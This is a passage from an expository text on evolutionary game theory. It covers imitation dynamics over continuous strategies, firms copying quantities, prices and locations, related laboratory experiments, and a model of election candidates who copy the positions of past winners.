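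Biologists call this evolutionary branching and study it as a way one species might become two. Their usual method, adaptive dynamics, follows a uniform population that changes by small mutations. The mean in the normal example above follows an equation of the same form, but adaptive dynamics has no equation for the variance, which determines the outcome here. When *a* is positive, the variance of the normal distribution becomes infinite at time 1/(2*aV*₀), because strategies on an unlimited line can become arbitrarily extreme.

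On an interval, the population can spread only as far as the ends. Cressman and Hofbauer proved that when *a* is positive and 2*a* + *b* is negative, every population that starts with some people at or arbitrarily near each end converges to a mixture of the two ends. In the example, half the population ends up at −1 and half at 1. Everyone then earns 1, compared with nothing when the whole population was at 0.

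The mixture is stable because, as with Hawks and Doves, each strategy does better when it is rarer. If 60% are at 1, the average strategy is 0.2, so people at 1 earn 0.4 and people at −1 earn 1.6. More people then copy those at −1 until the shares are equal again.

The groups can differ in size. On the interval from −1 to 3, with the same payoffs, strategies at the two ends earn the same when the average strategy is 2/3, which happens when 42% of the population is at 3 and 58% is at −1. The groups can also form away from the ends. Cressman and Hofbauer's argument also covers payoffs in which the benefit of distance from 0 eventually falls. For example, with the payoff 2*x*² − *x*⁴ − *xy*, the population splits evenly between −1 and 1 even if more extreme strategies are available.

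The outcome depends on the sign of *b*. If *a* and *b* are both positive, players gain from being extreme and from being on the same side as their opponents. The population then gathers at one end, and the starting distribution again determines which end.

### A CSS that does not attract

Louge asked whether a CSS always attracts populations that fill an interval around it, and found that it does not. The counterexample builds on one by Eshel and Sansone and has the payoff

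(*x* − *y*)⁴ − 2*x*⁴ − 2*y*⁴.

The strategy 0 is a strict equilibrium, a CSS and a neighbourhood invader. When everyone plays *y*, each person earns −4*y*⁴, while a newcomer playing 0 earns −*y*⁴. But if the population starts evenly spread between −ε and ε, someone at 0 earns −0.2ε⁴, the average person earns 0.27ε⁴, and people at either end earn 0.8ε⁴. Payoffs rise from the centre to the ends, so the population leaves 0 and splits into two groups at −ε and ε.

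The conditions in the previous table do not reveal this because each assumes that everyone starts at the same strategy. If everyone plays *y*, a newcomer playing 0 does better than the residents, but the best reply is on the other side of 0, 3.8 times as far from it as *y* is. When people are on both sides of 0, those on the right do best against those on the left, and vice versa.

Louge's payoff function is unusually flat at the equilibrium because it contains only fourth powers. Both *a* and *b* are zero there, so the quadratic analysis does not apply. Cressman and Hofbauer argue that when the quadratic terms satisfy the CSS conditions strictly, a CSS attracts populations that fill a narrow enough interval around it, even if the payoff also has higher-order terms. So Louge's example does not undermine the use of a CSS in games with ordinary smooth payoffs, although populations that start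 far away may behave differently.

Louge also shows that convergence can be restored if the ESS *x*\* is dominance solvable, meaning that the best reply to any nearby strategy is closer to *x*\* than that strategy is. In that case, if payoffs are continuous and have a single peak in the player's own strategy, a population that fills a narrow interval around *x*\* converges weakly to *x*\*. The proof removes dominated strategies, as in the quadratic case.

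Under these assumptions, every dominance solvable strategy is a CSS. The converse holds if the best reply rises with the opponent's strategy (strategic complementarity). In that case, if the game has only one equilibrium and it is a CSS, the population converges to it when the starting strategies fill any interval that contains it. The auction meets these conditions, so bidders who copy one another end up bidding half their values. However, a single newcomer who bids that way may earn less than the others.

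Dominance solvability is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. With payoffs *ax*² + *bxy* and *a* = −1, the best reply to *y* is *by*/2, so 0 is dominance solvable if *b* is between −2 and 2. But the replicator dynamics also converge for *b* = −3. The best reply to 0.1 is then −0.15, and if everyone switched to the best reply at once, the population would jump back and forth across 0, further each time. Under proportional imitation, only a few people switch at a time, and the population converges to 0.

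### Evolutionary robustness

None of the conditions so far guarantees stability when closeness is defined in the weak sense and the starting population may have any shape. *On the dynamic foundation of evolutionary stability in continuous models* (Oechssler and Riedel, 2000) makes this point about the ESS, the CSS, uninvadability and the neighbourhood invader strategy, and proposes a stronger condition, evolutionary robustness. A population *P* is evolutionarily robust if it earns more against every weakly close population *Q* than *Q* earns against itself.

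Unlike a CSS, a robust population has to do well against spread-out groups as well as uniform ones. In Louge's example, 0 is not robust, because a group spread evenly over a narrow range around 0 earns more against itself than someone playing 0 earns against that group.

Oechssler and Riedel proved that evolutionary robustness ensures stability under the replicator dynamics in doubly symmetric games, where both players always receive the same payoff. The game with payoff *ax*² + *bxy* becomes doubly symmetric when we add the term *ay*², which does not affect the dynamics. The strategy 0 is evolutionarily robust exactly when *a* and *a* + *b* are both negative, by the formula for how much a player at 0 earns above the average.

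Robustness therefore excludes some equilibria that attract most populations in practice. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1.5, 0 is not robust, because in a population entirely at 0.1, someone at 0.1 does better than someone at 0. Yet every population that fills an interval around 0 converges to 0. The appropriate condition depends on whether there are gaps between the strategies in the population. If imitators make small copying errors, gaps tend to fill, and the weaker CSS condition is usually enough.

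### Equilibria spread along the line

Some equilibria use infinitely many strategies. In Maynard Smith and Price's contest of persistence, for example, the animals' limits have the density (1/*v*)e^(−*x*/*v*), where *v* is the value of the prize. Van Veelen and Spreij (2009) proved in *Evolution in games with a continuous action space* that a state that attracts every population close to it, under either measure, must use only finitely many strategies, so these equilibria cannot attract all nearby populations.

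Their argument relies on missing strategies never returning under the replicator equation. In the persistence contest, about 0.4% of animals have limits between *v* and 1.01*v*. If they all disappear, the new population is very close to the old one, even under the strict measure, but no animal will ever have a limit in that range again. Any state with infinitely many strategies contains arbitrarily small groups whose removal has this effect.

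Under the weak measure the restriction is even tighter, because a state can attract all nearby populations only if each of its strategies is isolated from all other available strategies. On a continuous line, no strategy is isolated. A population in which everyone plays 0 is weakly close to one in which everyone plays 0.0001, but the second population stays at 0.0001 because its members have no other strategy to imitate. Theorists therefore usually consider only starting populations that contain the equilibrium strategies, or strategies arbitrarily close to them.

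Hingu, Mallikarjuna Rao and Shaiju (2016), in *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games*, proved a converse for states with finitely many strategies. Such a state is stable and attracts every population close enough to it in the strict sense if it earns more against each of those populations than they earn against themselves. The population split evenly between −1 and 1 meets this condition, so it returns to the even split if a few people switch to other strategies.

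For states with a density, van Veelen and Spreij recommend the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a third measure of closeness. It is the average, under the equilibrium distribution, of the logarithm of the equilibrium density divided by the population's density. The divergence is infinite if the population is missing a range of strategies that the equilibrium uses, so such populations never count as close. Oechssler and Riedel proved that in the persistence contest, every population with a finite divergence from the equilibrium converges to it.

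## Firms that copy each other's quantities, prices and locations

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is their combined output. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. A firm that switches alone to 3 or 5 earns 15, so producing 4 each is a Nash equilibrium, called the Cournot equilibrium after Augustin Cournot, who studied such markets in 1838. If the firms could agree to produce 3 each, each would earn 18. If they produce 6 each, the price falls to zero, the cost of production, and they earn nothing. Economists call this the competitive or Walrasian outcome.

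Whether firms that copy success end up producing 4 or 6 depends on whom they compare themselves with. Suppose there are many such markets, every firm produces 4, and one firm switches to 5. It earns 15. Firms in other markets earn 16, so they have no reason to copy it. But the extra output lowers the price to 3 and leaves its rival earning only 12, so the rival copies it if it compares their profits.

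### Copying firms in other markets

The replicator equation describes firms that copy firms in other markets, because in a large population where firms meet in random pairs, a firm that observes another's profit almost never observes its own rival's. Oechssler and Riedel proved that such a population converges weakly to the Cournot equilibrium if some firms produce the equilibrium quantity at the start. Their proof covers every market in which, as output rises, the price falls in a straight line and the cost of an extra unit never falls.

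If we measure output from 4, profits in the example have the quadratic form of the previous section with *a* = *b* = −1. With an average output of *m* and a variance of *V*, a firm that produces 4 therefore earns more than the average firm by

*V* + 2(*m* − 4)².

This growth rate is positive unless every firm produces 4, so the share of firms producing 4 keeps growing. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, the growth rate must eventually shrink to zero. The variance then falls to zero too, and the average reaches 4.

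Since *a* and *b* are both negative, 4 is also a CSS. The formulas for normally distributed strategies apply as long as very few firms produce enough to make the price negative. If outputs start with a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.25, then after 6 units of time the mean is 4.125 and the variance is 0.06.

### Copying a rival

Within a single market, the same kind of imitation can instead drive profits to zero. When one firm raises its output from 4 to 5 and its rival copies it, both earn 10. If one of them then produces 6, it earns 6 and its rival earns 5, so the rival copies it. Both now produce 6 and earn nothing. A firm that returned to 4 would raise its own profit from 0 to 8, but its rival would earn 12. It would therefore copy its rival and go back to 6.

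Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved in general that imitation leads firms to the competitive outcome. In his model, a fixed number of identical firms share one market. Occasionally, a firm gets the chance to change its output and copies whichever firm earned most in the last period. Firms also sometimes experiment. As experiments become rarer, the share of time the market spends at the competitive outcome approaches 100%.

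One firm's experiment with a new output can move the market to the competitive outcome but not away from it. If both firms produce the same amount, below 6, and one switches to 6, it earns more than its rival, and the rival copies it. Once both produce 6, a firm that changes its output does worse than its rival and changes back. If production has a cost and firms produce so much that the price falls below it, the smallest producer loses the least, so the others copy it and output falls.

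When firms imitate each other, the number of firms doesn't affect the outcome as long as there are at least two. In the Cournot equilibrium, however, total output rises with the number of firms. If the price is 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is total output, then *Q* is 8 with two firms and 10.9 with ten, and it approaches 12 as the number of firms grows.

### Relative profit and spite

Firms that copy the best performer in their own market spread whatever gives a firm a lead over its rivals, even if it lowers everyone's profit. If one firm produces *x* and the other *y*, the first leads by

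(*x* − *y*)(12 − *x* − *y*).

When the rival produces 4, this lead is greatest at *x* = 6, where the firm earns 12 and the rival 8. Compared with the Cournot equilibrium, producing 6 lowers the firm's profit by 4 and the rival's by 8. When the rival produces 6, the lead is −(*x* − 6)², so the firm can't get ahead by producing any other amount.

Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it harms the actor but harms others more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, applied the idea to firms. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that we can treat surviving firms as if they maximised profits. Schaffer showed that this need not hold when firms are large enough to affect one another. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it can still be more likely to survive than its competitors.

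The usual definition of an ESS has to change for small groups, because in a market of four firms, a firm that deviates competes directly with all three others. In a small group, a strategy is an ESS if a single member who deviates from it earns no more than those who keep to it. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2005), in *The evolutionary stability of perfectly competitive behavior*, credit this definition to Schaffer and show that the competitive output satisfies it. They trace the result to the fact that a firm gains less from producing more when total output is already high.

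Other contests share this feature. Suppose two players spend money to win a prize of 100, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. In the Nash equilibrium, each spends 25 and expects to gain 25. If they copy whoever does better, they end up spending 50 each and gaining nothing on average. A player who then cut spending to 25 would expect to gain 8.3, but the other would expect to gain 16.7.

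### Longer memories and unequal costs

Firms in Vega-Redondo's model remember only the last period. In the example, a firm that remembers earning 16 when both firms produced 4 has a reason to return to 4 after trying 5. Alós-Ferrer's *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* (2001) found that if firms remember at least one earlier period, the market can settle at any quantity from the Cournot output to the competitive one.

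For example, suppose both firms produce 5 and earn 10 each. If one tries 6, it earns 6 and its rival earns 5, and both remember earning 10 when each produced 5. If one tries 4, it earns 12, but its rival earns 15 by producing 5. Either way, both return to 5. Memory does not sustain an agreement to produce 3 each, because a firm that switches to 4 earns 20, more than the 18 that both remember.

Small differences in costs also undermine the result. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that with even the slightest difference, the market spends some of its time at every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount. Suppose both firms produce 5, but one pays 0.1 per unit and the other pays nothing. If the low-cost firm cuts its output to 4.9, it earns 10.29 and its rival earns 10. The rival then copies the cut, although the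 low-cost firm earns more only because its costs are lower. Output can therefore drift down as well as up.

Apesteguia and colleagues then ran experiments with unequal costs and found that the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well. The proof is about the very long run, so output may not move far from the competitive level within one session.

### What students do when they can see their rivals

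Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, tested whether firms produce more when they can copy rivals. They formed 30 markets of four students each, who stayed together for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1. Total output would be 49.5 if the firms maximised their joint profit, 79.2 in the Cournot equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome. In each round a student could change output only with probability 2/3, as in the theory. The five versions of the experiment, with six markets each, differed in what students knew:

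| What students knew | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Demand, costs and the rivals' combined output | 82.6 |
| The same, plus each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Only their own profit | 93.6 |
| Each rival's output and profit, but nothing about the market | 138.9 |
| The same, plus a general description of the market | 96.4 |

Students learned from the general description that the firms were alike, that conditions would not change and that the price fell as total output rose. The last row leaves out one market, in which a student chose 99 or 100 in 18 of the last 20 rounds.

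High output does not prove imitation. The 96.4 in the last row is close to the competitive outcome, but so is the 93.6 of students who saw nobody else's results and could not copy anyone. In the fourth version, students lost money in almost every round, which suggests confusion more than copying. The best evidence for imitation comes from comparing the first two versions. Both groups knew the market and had a calculator that showed the most profitable reply to any output by their rivals, but the group that also saw individual profits produced significantly more.

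Huck and colleagues also estimated what each student responded to when changing output. In the second version, students on average put a weight of 0.37 on the best reply, 0.34 on the average output of the others and only 0.11 on the output of the most profitable firm. Six of the 24 students responded significantly to the most profitable firm. In the last version, where students could not calculate a best reply, the weight on the most profitable firm's output was 0.44. A minority of imitators therefore probably raised output in the second version.

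A firm that sees only its own profit can still compare it with what it earned before. Huck and colleagues simulated firms that kept changing output in the same direction if the last change raised their profit, and reversed direction if it lowered their profit. These firms ended up producing about 14.4 each, not far above the 12.4 that maximises joint profit, because everyone's profit rises when all the firms happen to cut output together. The students who saw only their own profit produced 23.4 each, so they did not learn in this way, at least not within 40 rounds.

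Regulators often worry that detailed information about rivals helps firms detect cheating on a secret agreement, and Huck and colleagues note that the European Commission often allowed trade associations to publish only industry totals. In the experiment, figures for individual firms made markets more competitive. However, the students could not talk to each other, and the price exceeded its collusive level in only 12 of 1,200 observations. There was so little collusion that the experiment could not show whether the information would have helped sustain it.

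In *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend found that people do not copy more when the market is harder to understand. Output changed in the more demanding versions mainly because players were disoriented and chose best replies less often.

### Rivals against strangers

Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, directly tested the difference between copying rivals and copying strangers. They put 162 participants into populations of nine and gave each person one of three roles. In each of 60 rounds, the computer formed three new markets, each with one person in every role, so people in the same role never competed. The price was 120 minus total output, and production cost nothing. Participants chose among five letters, which stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. An output of 20 maximises joint profit, 30 is the Cournot output and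 40 is the competitive one. Participants did not know the payoffs, but they knew that payoffs depended on their own choice and those of two others.

If everyone produces 30, each earns 900. If one of them switches to 40, that person earns 800 and the two rivals earn 600 each. The rivals therefore see a choice that earned more than theirs, while people in the same role in other markets, who still earn 900, see one that earned less. As in the two-firm example, copying rivals should lead to the competitive output and copying strangers to the Cournot output.

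The researchers also simulated players who copy the best performer 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random. The table compares the simulations with the participants' average output per person over all 60 rounds:

| Whose results participants saw | Long-run prediction | Simulation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their two rivals | 40 | 37.7 | 33.0 |
| The two strangers in the same role | 30 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
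| Both | 30, 36 or 40 | 33.6 | 31.7 |

The order is as predicted, and the differences are statistically significant. Participants saw their own profit in all three versions, so learning from one's own results alone cannot explain these differences. But the gap between watching rivals and watching strangers was 2.7 units, smaller than the 7.4 in the simulations.

Participants who watched strangers chose outputs close to the Cournot output on average, as the second row shows, but there is little sign that they converged to it. Someone choosing at random among the five outputs would average 29.8, with a variance of 57. The average individual variance of these participants was 54, so their choices were almost as scattered as random ones.

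Individual choices provide better evidence of copying. Depending on the version of the experiment, participants chose an output they had just observed in 58% to 73% of cases, and 75% to 89% of those choices were the output that had earned the most. About 10% of participants followed the best performer more than 80% of the time. When people changed their choice, the probability of switching to the best performer's output rose with the gap between that person's profit and their own, as under proportional imitation.

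Participants responded about two and a half times as strongly to a given payoff gap with a rival as to the same gap with a stranger. This is surprising because they did not know that all roles had the same payoffs, so a stranger in the same role was safer to copy. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that people may care about doing worse than a direct competitor. If so, the replicator equation fits a large population of firms less well than its derivation from imitation suggests, because firms most want to copy rivals in their own market.

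### Copying locations

Hotelling's two sellers on a street move to the centre if prices are fixed, and copying does not change that. One seller gains exactly the customers the other loses, so a seller who wants to beat the rival makes the same choices as one who wants as many customers as possible.

With more than two shops, copying the most successful one need not lead to the Nash equilibrium. On a street that runs from 0 to 100, with customers spread evenly, the Nash equilibrium for four shops has two at 25 and two at 75. Suppose all four start at 40 and copy whichever does best. If one moves to 39, it gets 39.5% of the customers and the others get 20.2% each, so they follow it. If it moves to 41, it gets 59.5%, and they follow it too. The shops stay together but wander, and nothing draws them to the centre. Once the group is within about 25 of either end, a shop that takes a small step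 further out gets a smaller share than the others, so they don't follow it.

Products can also differ in several characteristics at once, such as size, colour and sweetness. Hehenkamp and Wambach (2010), in *Survival at the Center*, studied such a market using Schaffer's definition of an ESS and Vega-Redondo's analysis of rare experiments, and found that imitating firms move to the centre on every dimension. By contrast, according to Hanaki, Tanimura and Vriend, Irmen and Thisse found in 1998 that firms that reason their way to an equilibrium differ as much as possible in one dominant characteristic and match each other in the rest.

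### Locations and prices together

Shops normally have a good reason to stay apart, because customers who live near one shop will not walk to the other to save a few cents. When travel costs rise with the square of the distance and two shops choose locations before prices, they settle at opposite ends of the street in equilibrium. Matsumura, Matsushima and Yamamori (2010), in *Evolution of Competitive Equilibrium with Endogenous Product Differentiation*, found that imitators do not discover this advantage. In the long run, both shops stand at the centre and charge the lowest possible price, which is practically equal to cost.

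In their model, a shop that earned less than its rival copies both the rival's price and its distance from the centre. Two shops with the same price and the same distance from the centre earn the same, so neither changes until one experiments. The argument then has three steps:

- If one shop moves closer to the centre and keeps its price, it gets more than half the customers, so the rival copies the move.
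- Once both are at the centre, a shop that cuts its price slightly gets every customer, so the rival copies the cut.
- When both are at the centre with the lowest price, a shop that raises its price loses all its customers, and one that moves away loses some. In both cases the shop changes back.

The third step depends on shops changing either price or location in a single experiment, but not both. Suppose the street has length 1, travelling a distance *d* costs *d*², and both shops are at the centre charging 0.01. If one shop moves to one end of the street and raises its price to 0.13 at the same time, it keeps 13% of the customers and earns 0.0169. Its rival earns only 0.0087, so it copies the new price and moves to the opposite end. Both then earn 0.065.

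Matsumura and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is crucial. They justify it by supposing that one manager sets prices, another chooses locations, and each rarely experiments. That may suit a firm making small adjustments, but a company launching a distinctive product usually has to set its price at the same time. A single successful launch could break up the cluster at the centre.

### Clustering without copying

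Shops can also gather at the centre without copying anyone. Hanaki, Tanimura and Vriend (2017), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Revisited*, simulated three to eight players who choose locations at fixed prices. Each period, every player moves to the best location given the others' locations in the previous period, except that with probability 0.001 a player chooses at random. The players spend almost all their time close to the centre, and they get closer when the available locations are more finely spaced. Hanaki and colleagues also proved that, with three or more players, no Nash equilibrium in which players choose definite locations survives in the long run.

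The four-shop equilibrium, with two shops at 25 and two at 75, shows why. A shop at 25 gets 25% of the customers, but it would get the same share anywhere between 25 and 75, so it has no reason to stay. If it moves to 40, the shop left at 25 can raise its share from 32.5% to 39.5% by moving to 39. The pairs then break up. Once the shops have gathered on one side of the centre, the best location is just beyond the group on the side with more customers. All the shops move there, and the group shifts towards the centre until it passes it and turns back. Shops that copy have no such tendency because they follow the first successful experiment in either direction.

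Experiments give mixed support. Hanaki and colleagues report that earlier laboratory studies with three and four players found more choices near the centre than equilibrium predicts. Kephart and Friedman (2015), in *Hotelling revisits the lab*, repeated the four-player game in two ways. Players again failed to converge to the equilibrium when they chose simultaneously in each round, but they clearly converged towards it, with pairs at 25 and 75, when they could move at any time.

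This second result is hard to reconcile with either explanation. Hanaki and colleagues found clustering even when only one simulated player moved at a time, so letting players take turns is not enough to produce the pairs. Copying the best performer would break up the pairs. If one shop moves from 25 to 26, its former neighbour's share rises to 25.5% while the shares of those at 75 drop to 24.75%, so imitators at 75 would jump to 25. People who can react continuously may foresee that leaving a pair would prompt others to follow.

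### Prices alone

Price competition without locations is harder to analyse in a large population. In the Bertrand model, two firms sell the same product, the cheaper one gets every customer, and firms with equal prices share the market. In the only Nash equilibrium, both firms charge exactly what a unit costs. Oechssler and Riedel point out that this equilibrium is not even an ESS.

Suppose a unit costs 2, customers buy 12 − *p* units at price *p*, and every firm in a large population charges 2. All of them earn nothing. If 1% of firms switch to a price of 4, they sell nothing when they meet a firm that charges 2, but when they meet each other they split a profit of 16 evenly. They therefore earn 0.08 on average, and their share of the population grows. A firm charging slightly less than 4 would then earn more, since it wins all the customers when it meets a firm charging 4.

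If firms must set prices in whole cents, this undercutting stops at 2.01, one cent above cost. When the other firms charge 2.01, a firm that charges more sells nothing, and one that charges 2.00 makes no profit. Oechssler and Riedel cite Hehenkamp's proof that the smallest price above cost is the only stable rest point and attracts populations globally. If prices can vary continuously, there is no smallest price above cost, so no such rest point exists.

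To see what difference a continuum of prices makes, Oechssler and Riedel removed a range of prices just above cost. If firms can charge 2 or less, or 2.50 or more, but nothing in between, 2.50 becomes a strict equilibrium and attracts nearby populations. This convergence is stronger than weak convergence because the share of firms charging exactly 2.50 approaches 100%. Their proof applies if at least 91.4% of firms start at 2.50. If only the prices between 2 and 2.01 are missing, at least 99.8% must start at 2.01. The set of starting populations that their proof covers shrinks to nothing as the gap closes.

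Without a gap, Oechssler and Riedel could prove only that prices below cost die out, if some firms start with prices above cost at which customers still buy. They expected prices to gather near cost, but could not rule out the survival of firms charging exactly cost, or even of firms whose prices are so high that nobody buys from them. They left the long-run distribution of prices an open question.

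## Candidates who copy the positions of past winners

Election candidates choose positions much as shops with fixed prices choose locations. If two candidates each choose the best response to the other, both take the median voter's position. In *Replicating Electoral Success*, Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues (2025) proved that candidates who instead copy the positions of past winners move to the centre when two, three or four run in each election, but not when five or more do.

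### The model

Positions run from 0 to 1, and voters are spread evenly along this line. Each voter votes for the nearest candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins (plurality rule). Every election has *k* candidates. A candidate with rivals on both sides gets a vote share equal to half the distance between those rivals. The leftmost candidate gets all the voters further left and half of those between that candidate and the nearest rival, and the same applies in reverse to the rightmost candidate.

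Elections take place in generations, with infinitely many separate elections in each. Every candidate picks a random winner from the previous generation and adopts that winner's position. The starting distribution of positions is symmetric around 1/2, and no single position has a positive share of the candidates.

Let *f*₀(*x*) be the density of candidates at position *x* at the start, and *f*ₜ(*x*) the density of winners in generation *t*. Any of the *k* candidates could be the one at *x*, so

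*f*ₜ(*x*) = *k* × (chance that a candidate at *x* wins) × *f*ₜ₋₁(*x*).

This is a replicator equation in discrete time. The payoff is the chance of winning, and since one of the *k* candidates wins, the average payoff is 1/*k*. The equation multiplies the density at each position by the payoff there divided by the average payoff, the same rule that Axelrod applied to the programs in his tournament.

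The payoff is the chance of winning, not the number of votes, and this distinction matters when there are more than two candidates. Osborne (1993) points out in *Candidate Positioning and Entry in a Political Competition* that a candidate who cares only about votes would rather get four votes and lose to a rival with five than win with three votes against three rivals with two each.

### Two candidates

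With two candidates, the one closer to 1/2 wins. The winner therefore stands outside the interval from *x* to 1 − *x* only if both candidates do. Let *F*ₜ(*x*) be the share of winners to the left of *x*, for *x* below 1/2. By symmetry, 2*F*ₜ(*x*) is the share outside the interval, and each generation squares it:

2*F*ₜ(*x*) = [2*F*ₜ₋₁(*x*)]².

Applying this *t* times gives

*F*ₜ(*x*) = [2*F*₀(*x*)]^(2^*t*)/2.

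The population converges weakly to the median voter's position. If candidates start evenly spread, the share outside (0.4, 0.6) falls from 80% to 64%, 41%, 17% and 3% in four generations. The share outside the narrower interval (0.49, 0.51) takes a little longer to fall, from 98% at the start to 52% after five generations and below 1% after eight.

As in any population of pure imitators, positions missing at the start stay missing. If no candidate starts between 0.45 and 0.55, the candidates gather at 0.45 and 0.55.

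### Three and four candidates

With three candidates, the one closest to the median voter can lose. If they stand at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, the middle candidate gets only 1/6 of the vote and the others get 5/12 each. Even so, Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the candidate population still converges to the centre.

Their proof counts the line-ups in which a central candidate is certain to win. Call candidates between *x* and 1 − *x* inner and the rest outer, and let *p* be the share of candidates to the left of *x*. An inner candidate wins in each of these cases, and in their mirror images:

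- All three candidates are on the same side of 1/2 and at least one is inner. The one closest to 1/2 gets more than half the vote.
- All three are inner, with two on one side and one on the other.
- Two outer candidates are on the left and one inner candidate is on the right. The inner candidate gets more than half the vote.
- One outer and one inner candidate are on the left, and one inner candidate is on the right. The candidate on the right gets more votes than the outer one.

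The probabilities of these cases add up to 1 − 3*p*/2 − 2*p*³. If *s* = 2*p* is the share of outer candidates, then in the next generation

new *s* ≤ (3/4)*s* + *s*³/4.

If candidates start evenly spread, the share of them outside (0.4, 0.6) is therefore at most 0.45 after four generations and 0.10 after ten. The true share falls faster, because the count leaves out some elections that inner candidates win. For example, a candidate at 1/2 beats rivals at 0.1 and 0.9, with 40% of the vote to their 30% each.

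With four candidates, the same kind of count shows that the inner share can't fall, but not that it rises. For any *x* between 1/3 and 1/2, the line-ups that guarantee an inner winner have a total probability of 1 − 2*p*, which equals the share of inner candidates.

One more case tips the balance. Suppose three candidates are on the left, all closer to 1/2 than the point two thirds of the way from *x* to 1/2, and the fourth is an outer candidate on the right. The leftmost of the three gets more votes than the outer candidate, so an inner candidate wins. Adding this case gives

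*F*ₜ(*x*) ≤ *F*₀(*x*)[1 − 4(1/2 − *F*₀(*x*/3 + 1/3))³]^*t*.

The bracket is less than 1 whenever some candidates start close to the centre, so the outer share shrinks to zero. However, the bound falls very slowly. From an even start with *x* = 0.4, the bracket is 0.99985, so the bound takes about 4,700 generations to halve. In simulations, four candidates converge faster than the bound guarantees, but still much more slowly than two or three.

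### Why five candidates do not gather at the centre

A candidate with rivals on both sides loses votes to both. Suppose five candidates stand at 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.66. The one at 0.50, the median voter's position, comes last with 5% of the vote. The candidates at 0.45 and 0.55 get 7.5% and 8%, and the two outermost candidates get 40% and 39.5%.

If all candidates stand between 1/4 and 3/4, only the leftmost or the rightmost can win. A candidate between two others gets less than 1/4 of the vote, because those two are less than 1/2 apart. The leftmost candidate gets more than 1/4, because everyone from 0 to 1/4 and some voters beyond vote for them. The rightmost also gets more than 1/4, for the same reason.

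A candidate at exactly 1/2 therefore wins only if all the rivals are on the same side. Each of the *k* − 1 rivals is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so this happens with probability 2(1/2)^(*k*−1), or (1/2)^(*k*−2). Multiplying by *k* gives the factor by which the density at the centre changes in each generation:

| Candidates per election | Chance that a central candidate wins | Average candidate's chance | Density at the centre is multiplied by |
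|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 5/8 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/6 | 3/8 |

Each additional candidate halves the central candidate's chance of winning, while the average chance falls more slowly. With five or more candidates, a candidate at the centre has a below-average chance of winning. With exactly five, the density of candidates at the centre drops below 1% of its starting value within ten generations.

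These factors apply when no candidate stands outside (1/4, 3/4). Extreme rivals help a centrist, because a candidate with rivals on both sides can still win if they are far enough away. When three candidates are drawn uniformly from the whole line, a candidate at 1/2 wins with probability 7/12 instead of 1/2, so the density there grows by a factor of 7/4 in the first generation.

Extreme candidates cannot rescue convergence with five or more, however, because they would have to disappear for the population to gather at the centre. Suppose it did gather there. Nearly all candidates would eventually stand between 1/4 and 3/4, and the winner would nearly always be the leftmost or the rightmost. Now consider the quarter of candidates furthest to the left and the quarter furthest to the right. In an election with five candidates, both quarters are represented with probability

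1 − 2(3/4)⁵ + (1/2)⁵,

or about 56%, and the winner then comes from one of them. These two quarters make up half of the candidates but supply more than half of the winners, so the population spreads out, which contradicts the assumption that it was gathering at the centre. With four candidates the probability is only 43%, and there is no contradiction.

Long time steps can also prevent convergence, as in the hawk–dove game, but they are not the cause here. If only a few candidates changed position in each generation, the density at the centre would change more slowly but in the same direction, which depends only on whether (1/2)^(*k*−2) is above or below 1/*k*.

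With four candidates, if everyone starts between 1/4 and 3/4, the population converges to 1/2 even though the density at exactly 1/2 never changes. Candidates pile up in two peaks, one on each side of 1/2, that move ever closer to it, which is enough for weak convergence.

### Two clusters

Tomlinson and colleagues could not prove in general where candidates' positions end up when five or more candidates run in each election. They did show that the middle empties if everyone starts between 1/4 and 3/4. When candidates start evenly spread over that range, the density between 0.34 and 0.66 goes to zero. From that start, with five candidates per election, the share of candidates outside (0.375, 0.625) begins at 50% and is at least 56%, 63% and 71% in the next three generations.

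Simulations with 100,000 elections per generation ran for 200 generations, starting from candidate positions spread evenly over the whole line. With five, six or seven candidates, two clusters tended to form near 1/4 and 3/4.

Vote shares may explain why the clusters form there. Suppose the candidates in an election form two tight clusters at *x* and 1 − *x*, with at least two candidates in each. The outermost candidate in each cluster gets about *x* of the vote, the innermost gets about 1/2 − *x*, and any others get almost nothing. If the clusters are at 0.3 and 0.7, the outermost candidates get 30% and the innermost 20%, so someone on an outer edge wins. If the clusters are at 0.2 and 0.8, the shares are reversed and someone on an inner edge wins. At 1/4 and 3/4, neither edge has an advantage. This is a plausible reason for the simulated positions, but it does not prove that the clusters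 must end up there.

The simulations with eight candidates produced four clusters. With every other large number of candidates the researchers tried, up to 50, the simulations tended towards two, and the researchers have no explanation for the difference.

The simulated clusters also depend on a correction for chance. In the theory, the distribution of candidates is symmetric, but with a finite number of elections one side gets slightly more winners. To prevent this, each simulated candidate took the mirror image of the copied position half the time, for example 0.7 instead of 0.3. Without the mirroring, runs with six or more candidates differed from one another, and some behaved chaotically. Real candidates have no reason to mirror a winner's position, so the runs without mirroring are a better guide to what imitation would do, and for six or more candidates they give no single prediction.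 The central finding, that two to four candidates gather at the centre and five or more do not, held even with only 50 elections per generation and no mirroring.

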